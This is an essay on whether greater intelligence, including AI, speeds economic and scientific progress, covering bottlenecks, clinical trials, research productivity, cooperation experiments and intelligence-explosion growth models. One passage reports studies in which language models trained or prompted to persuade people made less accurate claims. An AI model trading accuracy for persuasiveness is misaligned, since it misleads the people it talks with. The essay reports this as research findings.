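Winning at chess or Hex takes only thought, but developing a drug also takes laboratories, patients, permits and years of waiting. Any of these other inputs can become a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the result. Greater intelligence then helps little until someone eases the bottleneck or finds a way around it.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to a project that is partly thinking and partly building, testing or waiting. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the speed of the whole project rises by a factor of

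1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If thinking takes half of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed, and thinking ten times faster would bring most of that gain. If thinking takes 80 per cent of the time, the limit is a fivefold speedup. Returns to faster thinking are therefore bounded, as long as the other steps take the same amount of time. But a researcher who finds a way to do without an experiment shortens those other steps, and Amdahl's law does not limit how much time this can save.

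### Inputs that substitute poorly for each other

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a laboratory where researchers have to summarize papers and pipette fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarizing, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper, and extra summaries can't make up for too little pipetting.

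Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 1 or more, adding enough of one input can raise output without limit. If σ is below 1, the scarce inputs limit how high output can go. In the extreme case, σ = 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

Suppose that thinking accounts for a share *a* of everything an economy pays for, and that AI makes it free and unlimited while the supply of all other inputs stays the same. The standard formula then multiplies output by

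(1 − *a*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If *a* is a half, output rises by 19 per cent at σ = 0.2, doubles at σ = 0.5 and grows sixteenfold at σ = 0.8. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones, in which output also rises by 19 per cent when AI replaces all cognitive labour and that labour makes up half of all inputs. That gain is small for such a huge change, but it depends heavily on σ, and nobody knows the value of σ for minds much better than human ones.

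The formula also leaves out people changing jobs. If the other half of the inputs were also labour, and everyone whose thinking AI replaced moved to that work and did it equally well, output would rise to 2.4 times its old level even at σ = 0.2. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040. Coey argues that AI may also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks themselves. For example, someone who still pipettes by hand gets more done if software detects a failed run on the first day instead of the last.

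### Amodei's five limits

An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things would still limit them:

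- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells don't grow faster because someone is thinking harder, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people do now.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and fears. Amodei thinks these have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
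- Physical laws limit how fast anything can travel and how little energy a computation can use.

These limits, except for physical laws, can loosen over time. An AI might learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator faster. Amodei therefore expects the other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, then less and less.

In biology, Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The prediction depends on his claim that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and some could have been made much earlier. His main example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which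 comes from a bacterial immune system. He writes that biologists had known about this immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments didn't show that they belonged to an immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. Much of the delay came before anyone had established what the sequences did. Repeated success is also ambiguous evidence of skill, because one discovery brings a researcher more money, better equipment and better students for the next. Amodei's argument still makes high returns plausible for this kind of discovery, but a tenfold increase is a guess.

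### A drug trial, limit by limit

According to McKinsey, a drug takes about ten years on average to get from its first trial in people to launch, and 10 to 12 per cent of drugs succeed. If finding the drug took another four years, an AI that found it instantly would shorten the process from 14 years to 10.

Amodei suggested in an interview that clinical trials could take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the time its trial takes. If the success rate rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, but each trial would take as long as before.

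Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile, mainly in women after the menopause. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way, so researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work. In the final stage of trials, 83.7 per cent of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. A final trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

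Four of Amodei's limits affect such a trial. Fractures are rare, so researchers have to wait for enough to occur. Falls, age and other illnesses also affect who breaks a bone, which adds noise. Data from people are scarce. Most AI systems for drug development learn from cells and animals, and only trials can supply the missing human data. Organizers also have to recruit patients and satisfy regulators. Physical laws hardly matter here, except through their effect on biology.

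But a trial's length depends more on the drug's quality than Teslo suggests. If 4 per cent of patients on the existing treatment have a fracture within three years, a three-year trial needs about 9,600 people to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit of a new drug that prevents 30 per cent of those fractures. If the drug prevents 60 per cent, about 2,000 people are enough. A trial of that better drug with 9,600 people could instead finish in seven or eight months, provided that fractures happened at a steady rate and the drug worked at once.

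Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and their small benefits are hard to measure. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months. They were also tested against a disease that was spreading fast, so researchers did not have to wait long for cases. For a drug that slows ageing, by contrast, Teslo expects that proving an effect on lifespan would take decades and very large numbers of patients.

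Slow trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accept early signs of benefit far more often for blood cancers. Companies may favour these cancers for other reasons too, but the study estimated that each year saved in reaching the market raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent. If AI designs better drugs but trials stay slow, many of the benefits may go to patients with diseases for which trials give quick results.

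### Why strong AI has changed output so little

AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but its effects barely show in economy-wide statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI had so far done little for US productivity growth. They think the recent pickup in growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

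Noahpinion quotes Teslo as calling the world "weirdly unchanged". Teslo blames friction from governance and institutions. London has a housing crisis even though builders have known for centuries how to put up homes. Planning rules and local opposition stop them, so a better architect would not help much.

Clifford Sosin, an investor, argues that the limit on intelligence is "contact with reality", because reasoning fills the gaps between facts that people already know. In *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, Sébastien writes that AI therefore does very well in coding, mathematics and law, where the rules are consistent and reasoning can get from the problem to the answer, while in biology, materials and economies someone has to run the experiment or build the prototype.

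If friction is the main problem, a country could get much more from AI by changing its rules. If Sosin is right, even a perfectly governed country would have to wait for bones to break. But better reasoning can reduce the number of new measurements needed. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured, and could then predict the shapes of many others without a new experiment for each.

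Low use may be a simpler explanation for the statistics. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. If AI saved a fifth of the time on 5 per cent of all work, output would rise by only about 1 per cent, however intelligent the AI was. The small effect so far is therefore weak evidence about what greater intelligence could eventually achieve.

Economists who expect AI to keep improving fast still tend to expect moderate economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but call 4 to 5 per cent a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than 10 per cent or more. Growth of 4 to 5 per cent would still double output in about 16 years. Anthropic's economic scenarios, described in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), range from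 2.4 to 15.4 per cent. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that consumer demand could also limit growth, because mass automation would shift output towards investment and shrink the consumer market that rewards further innovation.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that people and organizations will set the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will. But they argue that finding a bottleneck should lead to asking how to ease it. If trials are the slow step in medicine, for example, the next question is how to test drugs faster. They contrast this with a "technological determinism" that they say often ignores bottlenecks, and give as an example the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. The example is unfair to Amodei, who made that prediction in the same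 essay that lists the five limits. They actually disagree with him about how quickly AI could loosen those limits.

### Getting more from each experiment

Better planning can save a lot of time even if each experiment takes just as long. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chemicals, exactly one of which kills a certain bacterium. Each test takes a month and can include any mixture of the chemicals. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or 42 years. If the laboratory instead tests half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the right one, and so on, it needs only ten tests, or ten months.

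A cleverer plan takes one month. The laboratory gives each chemical a different binary number, written as ten zeros and ones. For each of the ten positions, it mixes all the chemicals that have a 1 there, and it tests the ten mixtures at the same time. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the effective chemical's number has a 1 in that position; otherwise it has a 0. Together, the ten results give the full number.

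After that there is almost nothing left to gain. Every plan takes at least a month, and nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities, so no plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten tests unless the laboratory already has some reason to rule chemicals out. Real savings would usually be smaller, because chemicals can interfere with one another and tests sometimes give wrong results. How much a more intelligent planner would gain in practice depends on how wasteful today's experiments are.

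Parallel work helps only when experiments don't depend on each other. With enough laboratories, a thousand independent month-long tests take one month. But twelve month-long tests take a year if each is planned from the results of the last, however many laboratories there are. Amodei thinks a tenfold speed-up in biology is possible because many, perhaps most, of its major discoveries are independent. But Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one year, because some experiments and equipment need several rounds of correction.

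Some of the waiting comes from how people organize the work. In the United States, a company usually has to apply to both the Food and Drug Administration and an ethics board before it first tests a drug in people. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Teslo reports, from informal interviews with industry leaders, that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones.

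Regulators can also accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, bone density could stand in for fractures, but the effort to qualify it took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process more than scientific difficulty. AI can help with the data, and Perrigo (2026) reports in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* that the company Formation Bio already uses AI to speed up trials. Teslo agrees that AI can draft documents and match patients to trials, but expects only small savings overall without deep regulatory reform.

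### Large gains without smarter individuals

Noah Smith thinks AI could transform production even if, as Chollet conjectured, individual minds are already close to a ceiling. One reason is that a society can add copies of artificial minds by building data centres. Amdahl's reasoning implies that more thinking alone would do little where physical work is the bottleneck. Smith therefore also counts on robots, which would directly increase the supply of physical work.

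AI could also spread know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that rivals cannot steal the method because no single employee knows all of it, and different workers use many small tricks, sometimes without noticing. A company could record its workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and let AI suggest improvements for the factory to try. This would still take experiments, but a factory runs all day and can try small changes quickly, unlike an osteoporosis trial.

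Smith's most speculative idea is that the world contains "cloud laws", patterns that are reliable enough to use but too complex for a person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without them. Smith suggests that economies, plasma or turbulence might have similar patterns. But language may be an unusually easy case, because people had already written trillions of words. A mind that could use such patterns would also be more intelligent than a person, and Smith accepts that their existence would mean Chollet is wrong.

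### Experiments on worker output and persuasion

Randomized experiments can measure how much a more capable model helps when people still do part of the work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. For each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model, translators worked 12.3 per cent faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations and they earned 16.1 per cent more per minute. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as more skilled ones.

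These are logarithmic returns to computing power. A model trained with a thousand times more computing power would make the translators perhaps 40 to 50 per cent faster. The translators themselves may be part of the limit, because they have to read and correct the text however good the model is. The experiment did not measure how fast a model could do the whole job alone.

Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time they needed for tasks by about 8 per cent. At that rate, the time would halve in about eight years. More computing power accounted for 56 per cent of the gain and better algorithms for the rest. The gains were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools than on tasks that required only analysis.

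Reforming a regulator or a planning system depends largely on persuading people. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues showed 25,982 people messages about American political issues written by 24 language models of very different sizes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Once the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent and on topic, size made no significant difference. The best models already wrote coherent, on-topic messages nearly every time, so they had little room to become more persuasive by improving on this.

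Models had more room to improve at persuasion in conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models trained with ten times as much computing moved people's opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

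The flat curve for single messages was therefore not a limit on persuasion in general. Still, changing a planning law is much harder than changing someone's survey answer, because the people who benefit from the law will resist and can use AI themselves. Persuasion matters most where opinion is evenly divided, since a shift of 1.6 points could decide a close vote.

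## Research productivity, complexity and cooperation in whole societies

Among individuals, income and invention keep rising with ability as far as anyone has measured. For whole societies, the returns to ability might fall faster, because people make the easiest discoveries first and large organizations are expensive to run. But the returns might also be higher, because one person's ability often benefits other people in ways that don't show up in that person's pay.

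### What a society gets from each researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth each researcher produces. If it stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing exponentially forever. Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college graduates. This gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

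The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is growth of about 35 per cent a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold. The other fields they studied mostly show the same pattern:

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
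|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |

The corn figures count only research on better seeds. When research on crop protection is included, research productivity falls 12-fold for corn and rises slightly for cotton. Output is the number of new approvals for drugs and years of life saved for heart disease, where clinical trials are the measure of effort.

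Research productivity in a field can rise before it falls, as it did in cancer research. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial rose in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than eight to just over one between 1985 and 2006.

These fields all kept improving because research effort grew about as fast as research productivity fell. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, yields of the main US crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, and the US economy kept growing. On these figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

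### Steep returns without a ceiling

Bloom and colleagues describe the decline with the formula

research productivity = α*A*^(−β)

where *A* is the level of technology, α is a constant and β measures how quickly returns diminish. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. Each doubling of *A* therefore cuts research productivity by 13 per cent for chips, but more than tenfold for the economy as a whole. Chip research became less productive so quickly because chips improved so much, and returns in that field actually diminish unusually slowly.

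Suppose that US productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and equipment, is growing at 1.5 per cent a year when the number of researchers stops rising. If growth stayed at 1.5 per cent, productivity would double in 46 years. With β at 3.4, it would take about 190 years to double and almost 2,000 more to double again. Returns in this model diminish very steeply, but productivity can keep rising without an upper limit.

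The size of the measured decline in research productivity depends partly on the unit. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Growth of 35 per cent a year meant that a chip in 2014 had about 3 million times as many transistors as one in 1971. Measured as transistors added per researcher, research productivity rose about 160,000-fold. Changing the unit makes much less difference for the whole economy. US productivity only roughly tripled over the period, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell more than tenfold.

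All these figures measure the return to adding researchers of human ability, which could be very different from the return to adding researchers with greater ability. The economist Ben Jones, whose work Bloom and colleagues cite, found that inventors are getting older when they first patent something and that research teams are getting larger. His explanation is that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. A mind that could learn a whole field in a day would largely avoid that problem.

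### Objections to the decline

If the study had missed much of the early research, it would have overstated the growth in research effort. Counting only Intel, for example, gives a 347-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, because Intel did just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Bloom and colleagues therefore include about 40 companies, and their most conservative measure still gives an eightfold fall.

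Duplication could also exaggerate the decline, since two teams that race to the same discovery use twice the effort to produce one idea. If the output of ideas rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, the 23-fold rise in US effort would have been equivalent to only a 4.8-fold rise, and research productivity would still have fallen about 8.5-fold, instead of 41-fold.

The figures for the whole US economy are evidence that returns diminish overall, and not only within each field, because they include new fields. Returns could diminish in every field but stay constant overall if society kept moving from exhausted fields to new ones, as when engineers turned from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. The studies of chips and crops each follow a single kind of product, so they are evidence against the explanation that researchers are now spread across more kinds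 of product, with no more of them working on each than before.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object to using growth as a measure of ideas at all. They linked patents to records of US firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had risen, as had measures that give more weight to important patents. A firm that spent 10 per cent more on research got about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7 per cent more by the 2010s. These are correlations within firms, so the extra spending may not have caused all of the extra patents.

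Patents also predicted growth in a firm's sales per worker about as well in recent years as in earlier ones. The decline was in growth that patents did not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, and they mention that regulation and market structure can also affect growth.

This is good evidence against the idea that researchers are simply running out of things to invent. But many important ideas are never patented, and patents vary in how much knowledge they represent. The return to society may have fallen even if the supply of ideas has not. If researchers find more ideas per dollar but the economy grows no faster, something else is limiting the benefit, just as slow trials limit the benefit of better drugs. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* accepts that several measures of innovation have declined, but treats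 a shortage of easy discoveries as only one possible explanation.

### Tainter on the cost of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter thinks that diminishing returns affect how whole societies solve problems, not only how they do research. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), he argues that societies become more complex by solving problems. They may add officials, specialists, laws or layers of command, all of which take resources to maintain. In *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* (2014), he argues that complexity works well at first but then brings diminishing returns, which leave a society less able to deal with its next problem.

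Tainter's main case is the Roman Empire. In the interview *Fragile, impermanent things*, he explains that the empire faced more and more challenges, especially in the third century AD, and responded with a bigger government and a bigger, more complex army. Peasants paid for both out of their harvests. The empire's costs kept rising even though it was only trying to keep what it had, until the system could no longer support itself. Tainter made the same argument about other societies in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). The Schumacher Center for a New Economics, which publishes selections from the book, lists the book's other main cases as the Maya and the Chaco society of the American Southwest.

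Spending more for the same result doesn't necessarily mean that the marginal return is low. The benefit of extra soldiers should be measured against what would have happened without them, rather than against the year before. If Rome's enemies had grown stronger, another legion could have been worth as much as earlier ones even if the frontier never moved. Similarly, some crop research only maintains yields that new pests and diseases would otherwise reduce.

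Archaeologists also disagree about how much collapsed. Anderson (2020), in *Review of Understanding Collapse*, points out that Roman and Maya languages and cultures outlasted their political systems. Lawler, in *Collapse?*, describes villages in north-east England that kept Roman ways after Roman rule ended, and quotes the archaeologist Colin Renfrew: "Collapses are perhaps more apparent than real." *Sudden losses of complexity*, in the London Review of Books, notes that the societies Tainter discusses ended in very different circumstances, which makes a single cause less likely.

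Tainter could reply that his theory is about political complexity, which a society can lose while its people keep their language. He would find it harder to explain why the eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted about a thousand years longer than the western half. Falling returns may have weakened both, but they cannot be the whole reason the western half fell.

In 2010 Tainter, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo looked for the same pattern in modern research. Their study, *Complexity and the productivity of innovation*, used US patent records and found that teams had grown while patents per inventor had fallen. This is compatible with the finding that patents per dollar have risen. For example, if a firm starts naming six employees on each patent instead of three, its patents per inventor may fall even though it spends no more on research.

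Complexity is also different from intelligence. A more intelligent government might find a simpler tax that raises the same money with fewer officials. Tainter's argument is therefore better evidence about the returns to adding organization than about the returns to thinking better.

### Ability and cooperation in groups

Some experiments suggest that ability benefits a group more than it benefits the person who has it. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested students' reasoning with visual puzzles called Raven's matrices. Two days later, the students played games in which both partners could gain by cooperating. Higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions, without knowing how they had been divided.

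The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated they got 48 points each, and if both defected they got 25. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner, so the average game lasted four rounds. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. If one player defected in the first round and both defected from then on, the first to defect could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

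At first, both groups cooperated about equally often. As they played more games with new partners, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40 per cent among the lower scorers.

Much of the difference came from lower scorers defecting just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but often ended the partnership. Small differences in the rate of defection add up quickly. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of defecting in any round, 94 per cent of cooperating pairs will still be cooperating three rounds later, compared with 74 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent.

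The higher scorers were not simply more generous. Except in one unusual session, cooperation was low in both groups when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, ability made no clear difference to how often players cooperated.

A later experiment with 214 people, reported in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), compared sessions grouped by intelligence score with mixed sessions. Over the first 20 games, players in the high-scoring sessions earned about 2.5 points more than those in the mixed sessions, while those in the low-scoring sessions earned about 5.6 points less. Mixing therefore raised the average by about 1.5 points. In later games, the high-scoring sessions no longer significantly outperformed the mixed ones, but the low-scoring sessions remained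 behind.

In this game, ability also benefits other people, but the returns to the group probably diminish as ability rises. The average ability of a mixed group is about halfway between those of the separate groups. If payoffs rose in a straight line with average ability, the mixed group's payoff would be halfway too, but it was higher. Returns must diminish eventually, because no group can average more than 48 points a round.

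Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less.

### From groups to nations

The economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence matters far more for nations than for individuals. *National IQ and National Productivity* (Jones, 2011) reports that a person who scores 15 IQ points higher than others in the same country earns about 15 per cent more, while a country whose average is 15 points higher is about 150 per cent more productive. On a logarithmic scale, the national difference is between six and seven times as large. *Hive Mind*, a blog post about Jones's later book of the same name, quotes an estimate of about six times.

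Jones suggests four reasons why intelligence may matter to a whole society. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to save more, cooperate more in repeated games, and support policies that favour markets and trade. They may also make it possible to use production methods in which one mistake ruins the product.

If ten workers each perform one step in making a product, and each gets it right 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of the products will work. If one worker improves to 99 per cent, the output of working products rises by 4 per cent. If all ten do, it rises by 51 per cent, more than ten times as much. A study of individual pay could easily miss this, because no worker's own improvement is worth much while the others keep making mistakes. The gain is still limited, because once everyone is right 99 per cent of the time, perfect work would add only another 11 per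 cent.

The comparison between nations is much weaker evidence than this reasoning might suggest. Prosperity could raise test scores as well as result from them, because rich countries can afford better schools and food. Jones himself describes evidence that lead, fluoride and poor nutrition lower scores.

The data are also unreliable. Jones relies on national IQ estimates that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled with colleagues. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, the psychologist Rebecca Sear says the samples are unrepresentative, with too many children or rural people for some countries, and the database has no scientific merit. Jelte Wicherts, a statistician who has studied Lynn's methods, describes the original work as unsystematic and biased towards what Lynn expected to find, and says later versions kept many of the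 same flaws.

Jones cited a 2010 paper on infectious disease as an example of research using Lynn's estimates. The Royal Society journal that published the paper decided in January 2024 to retract it because of problems with the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024). Jones points out that the estimates correlate with international tests in mathematics and science, but this correlation does not make them reliable for countries that did not take part in those tests. The 150 per cent figure is therefore not a usable estimate of what intelligence is worth to a nation. Jones's four mechanisms could still be real, and the experiments on cooperation directly support one of them.

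### Accumulated culture and individual brainpower

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people achieve more than other animals mainly because they copy one another and build on what earlier generations learned. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies the book's ideas to AI, gives the example of Arctic explorers who starved because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to build igloos, hunt local animals and make warm clothes. The explorers were unlikely to work this out for themselves in time, however clever they were.

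Henrich illustrates the argument with two imaginary peoples. A "Genius" thinks of a certain invention in one lifetime out of ten, and a "Butterfly" in only one out of a thousand. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten, and people have a 50 per cent chance of learning the invention from any friend who has it. In the long run, the share *x* of Geniuses with the invention satisfies

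*x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*x*

so *x* is about 18 per cent. The same reasoning gives about 99.9 per cent for the Butterflies. If the Geniuses also had ten friends each, they would reach about 99.9 per cent too, so among well-connected people a hundredfold advantage in inventiveness would make almost no difference to how many have the invention.

Although copying determines how widely an invention spreads, individual inventiveness could make a big difference to how soon anyone first comes up with it. Suppose there are 10,000 Butterflies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of making some harder invention in a lifetime. They would wait about 100 generations for it on average. The same number of people who were 100 times as inventive would wait only about one.

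*Limits to Learning* goes further and claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the human brain is much larger than a chimpanzee's and uses much more energy. Learning from others may itself require a powerful brain. The post also asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to the next 50 years of research papers. Many people would do better with the papers, but a civilization cannot make that choice, because its members have to write them.

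### Whether AI has made discovery easier

AI tests whether more or better thinking can reverse the decline in research productivity. Discovery has clearly sped up in mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture, both open for decades. OpenAI's system also settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, whose upper bound mathematicians had been lowering since 1969.

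The matrix result shows how faster discovery can use up a problem. Nobody will ever find a better exponent, so further research on that question has no return, however productive the researchers are. Mathematicians can turn to other questions, and some of the new methods may help answer them.

Mathematics suits AI especially well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. To calculate research productivity, we would also need to know how much the companies spent on building and running their systems, including on failed attempts. A few spectacular results are good evidence that AI can make discoveries, but not that research now achieves more per dollar.

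The Federal Reserve staff paper found little sign of a change in the wider economy so far. The patent data that Fort and colleagues used end in 2021, before most of the recent progress. New discoveries also take time to affect growth. A better algorithm found in October could hardly have changed that year's output, and a new drug would still be years away from approval.

If AI becomes a cheap substitute for human researchers, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it will rise, because the same spending will buy more research. But their formula implies that a one-time increase in research would speed up growth only temporarily. With β at 3.4, ten times as much research would double US productivity in about 19 years instead of 190, but the next doubling would take about 200 years at that higher level of research. To keep growth high, the amount or quality of research would have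 to keep rising.

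## Whether intelligence can keep improving itself when each step is harder

Research can keep growing without more people if it produces its own researchers. AI research may do this, because a better AI system can do more of the work of designing the next one. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

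Whether that follows depends on how much better each machine can make the next. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, and each machine designs another 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the twenty-fifth machine will be more than ten times as intelligent as a person.

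*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this a question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. The first nuclear reactor illustrates how much a small difference in such returns can matter. If each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction levels off. In Chicago in 1942, the average reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

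Yudkowsky also sets out the argument that self-improvement would soon stall. Most interesting problems seem to need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that invests *w* units of work in itself might gain only ln *w*. With 1,000 units, it gains 6.908. If it reinvests that, the gain rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

Against this, Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison oversimplified. The burden of a large brain was changing over the same period, and the pace of natural selection may be a poor guide to how hard an engineer would find the same improvements.

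### The growth equation

A simple equation covers most of these possibilities:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*ᵃ

Here *I* is intelligence in some absolute unit, *k* sets the pace, and *a* measures how strongly intelligence speeds up its own improvement. If *I* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year, these are the years it takes to reach higher levels:

| *a* | *I* after *t* years | Years to reach 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
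|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1*t* | 10 | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05*t*)² | 8.3 | 43 | 180 | 612 |
| 1 | e^(0.1*t*) | 6.9 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 |

When *a* is 0.5, intelligence grows with the square of time. Its percentage growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to 1 per cent when *I* reaches 100. But by then *I* is rising by one unit a year, ten times as much as at the start, and it never stops rising. When *a* is 1, growth is exponential. When *a* is 2, intelligence becomes infinite after ten years, and for any *a* above 1 it becomes infinite in a finite time.

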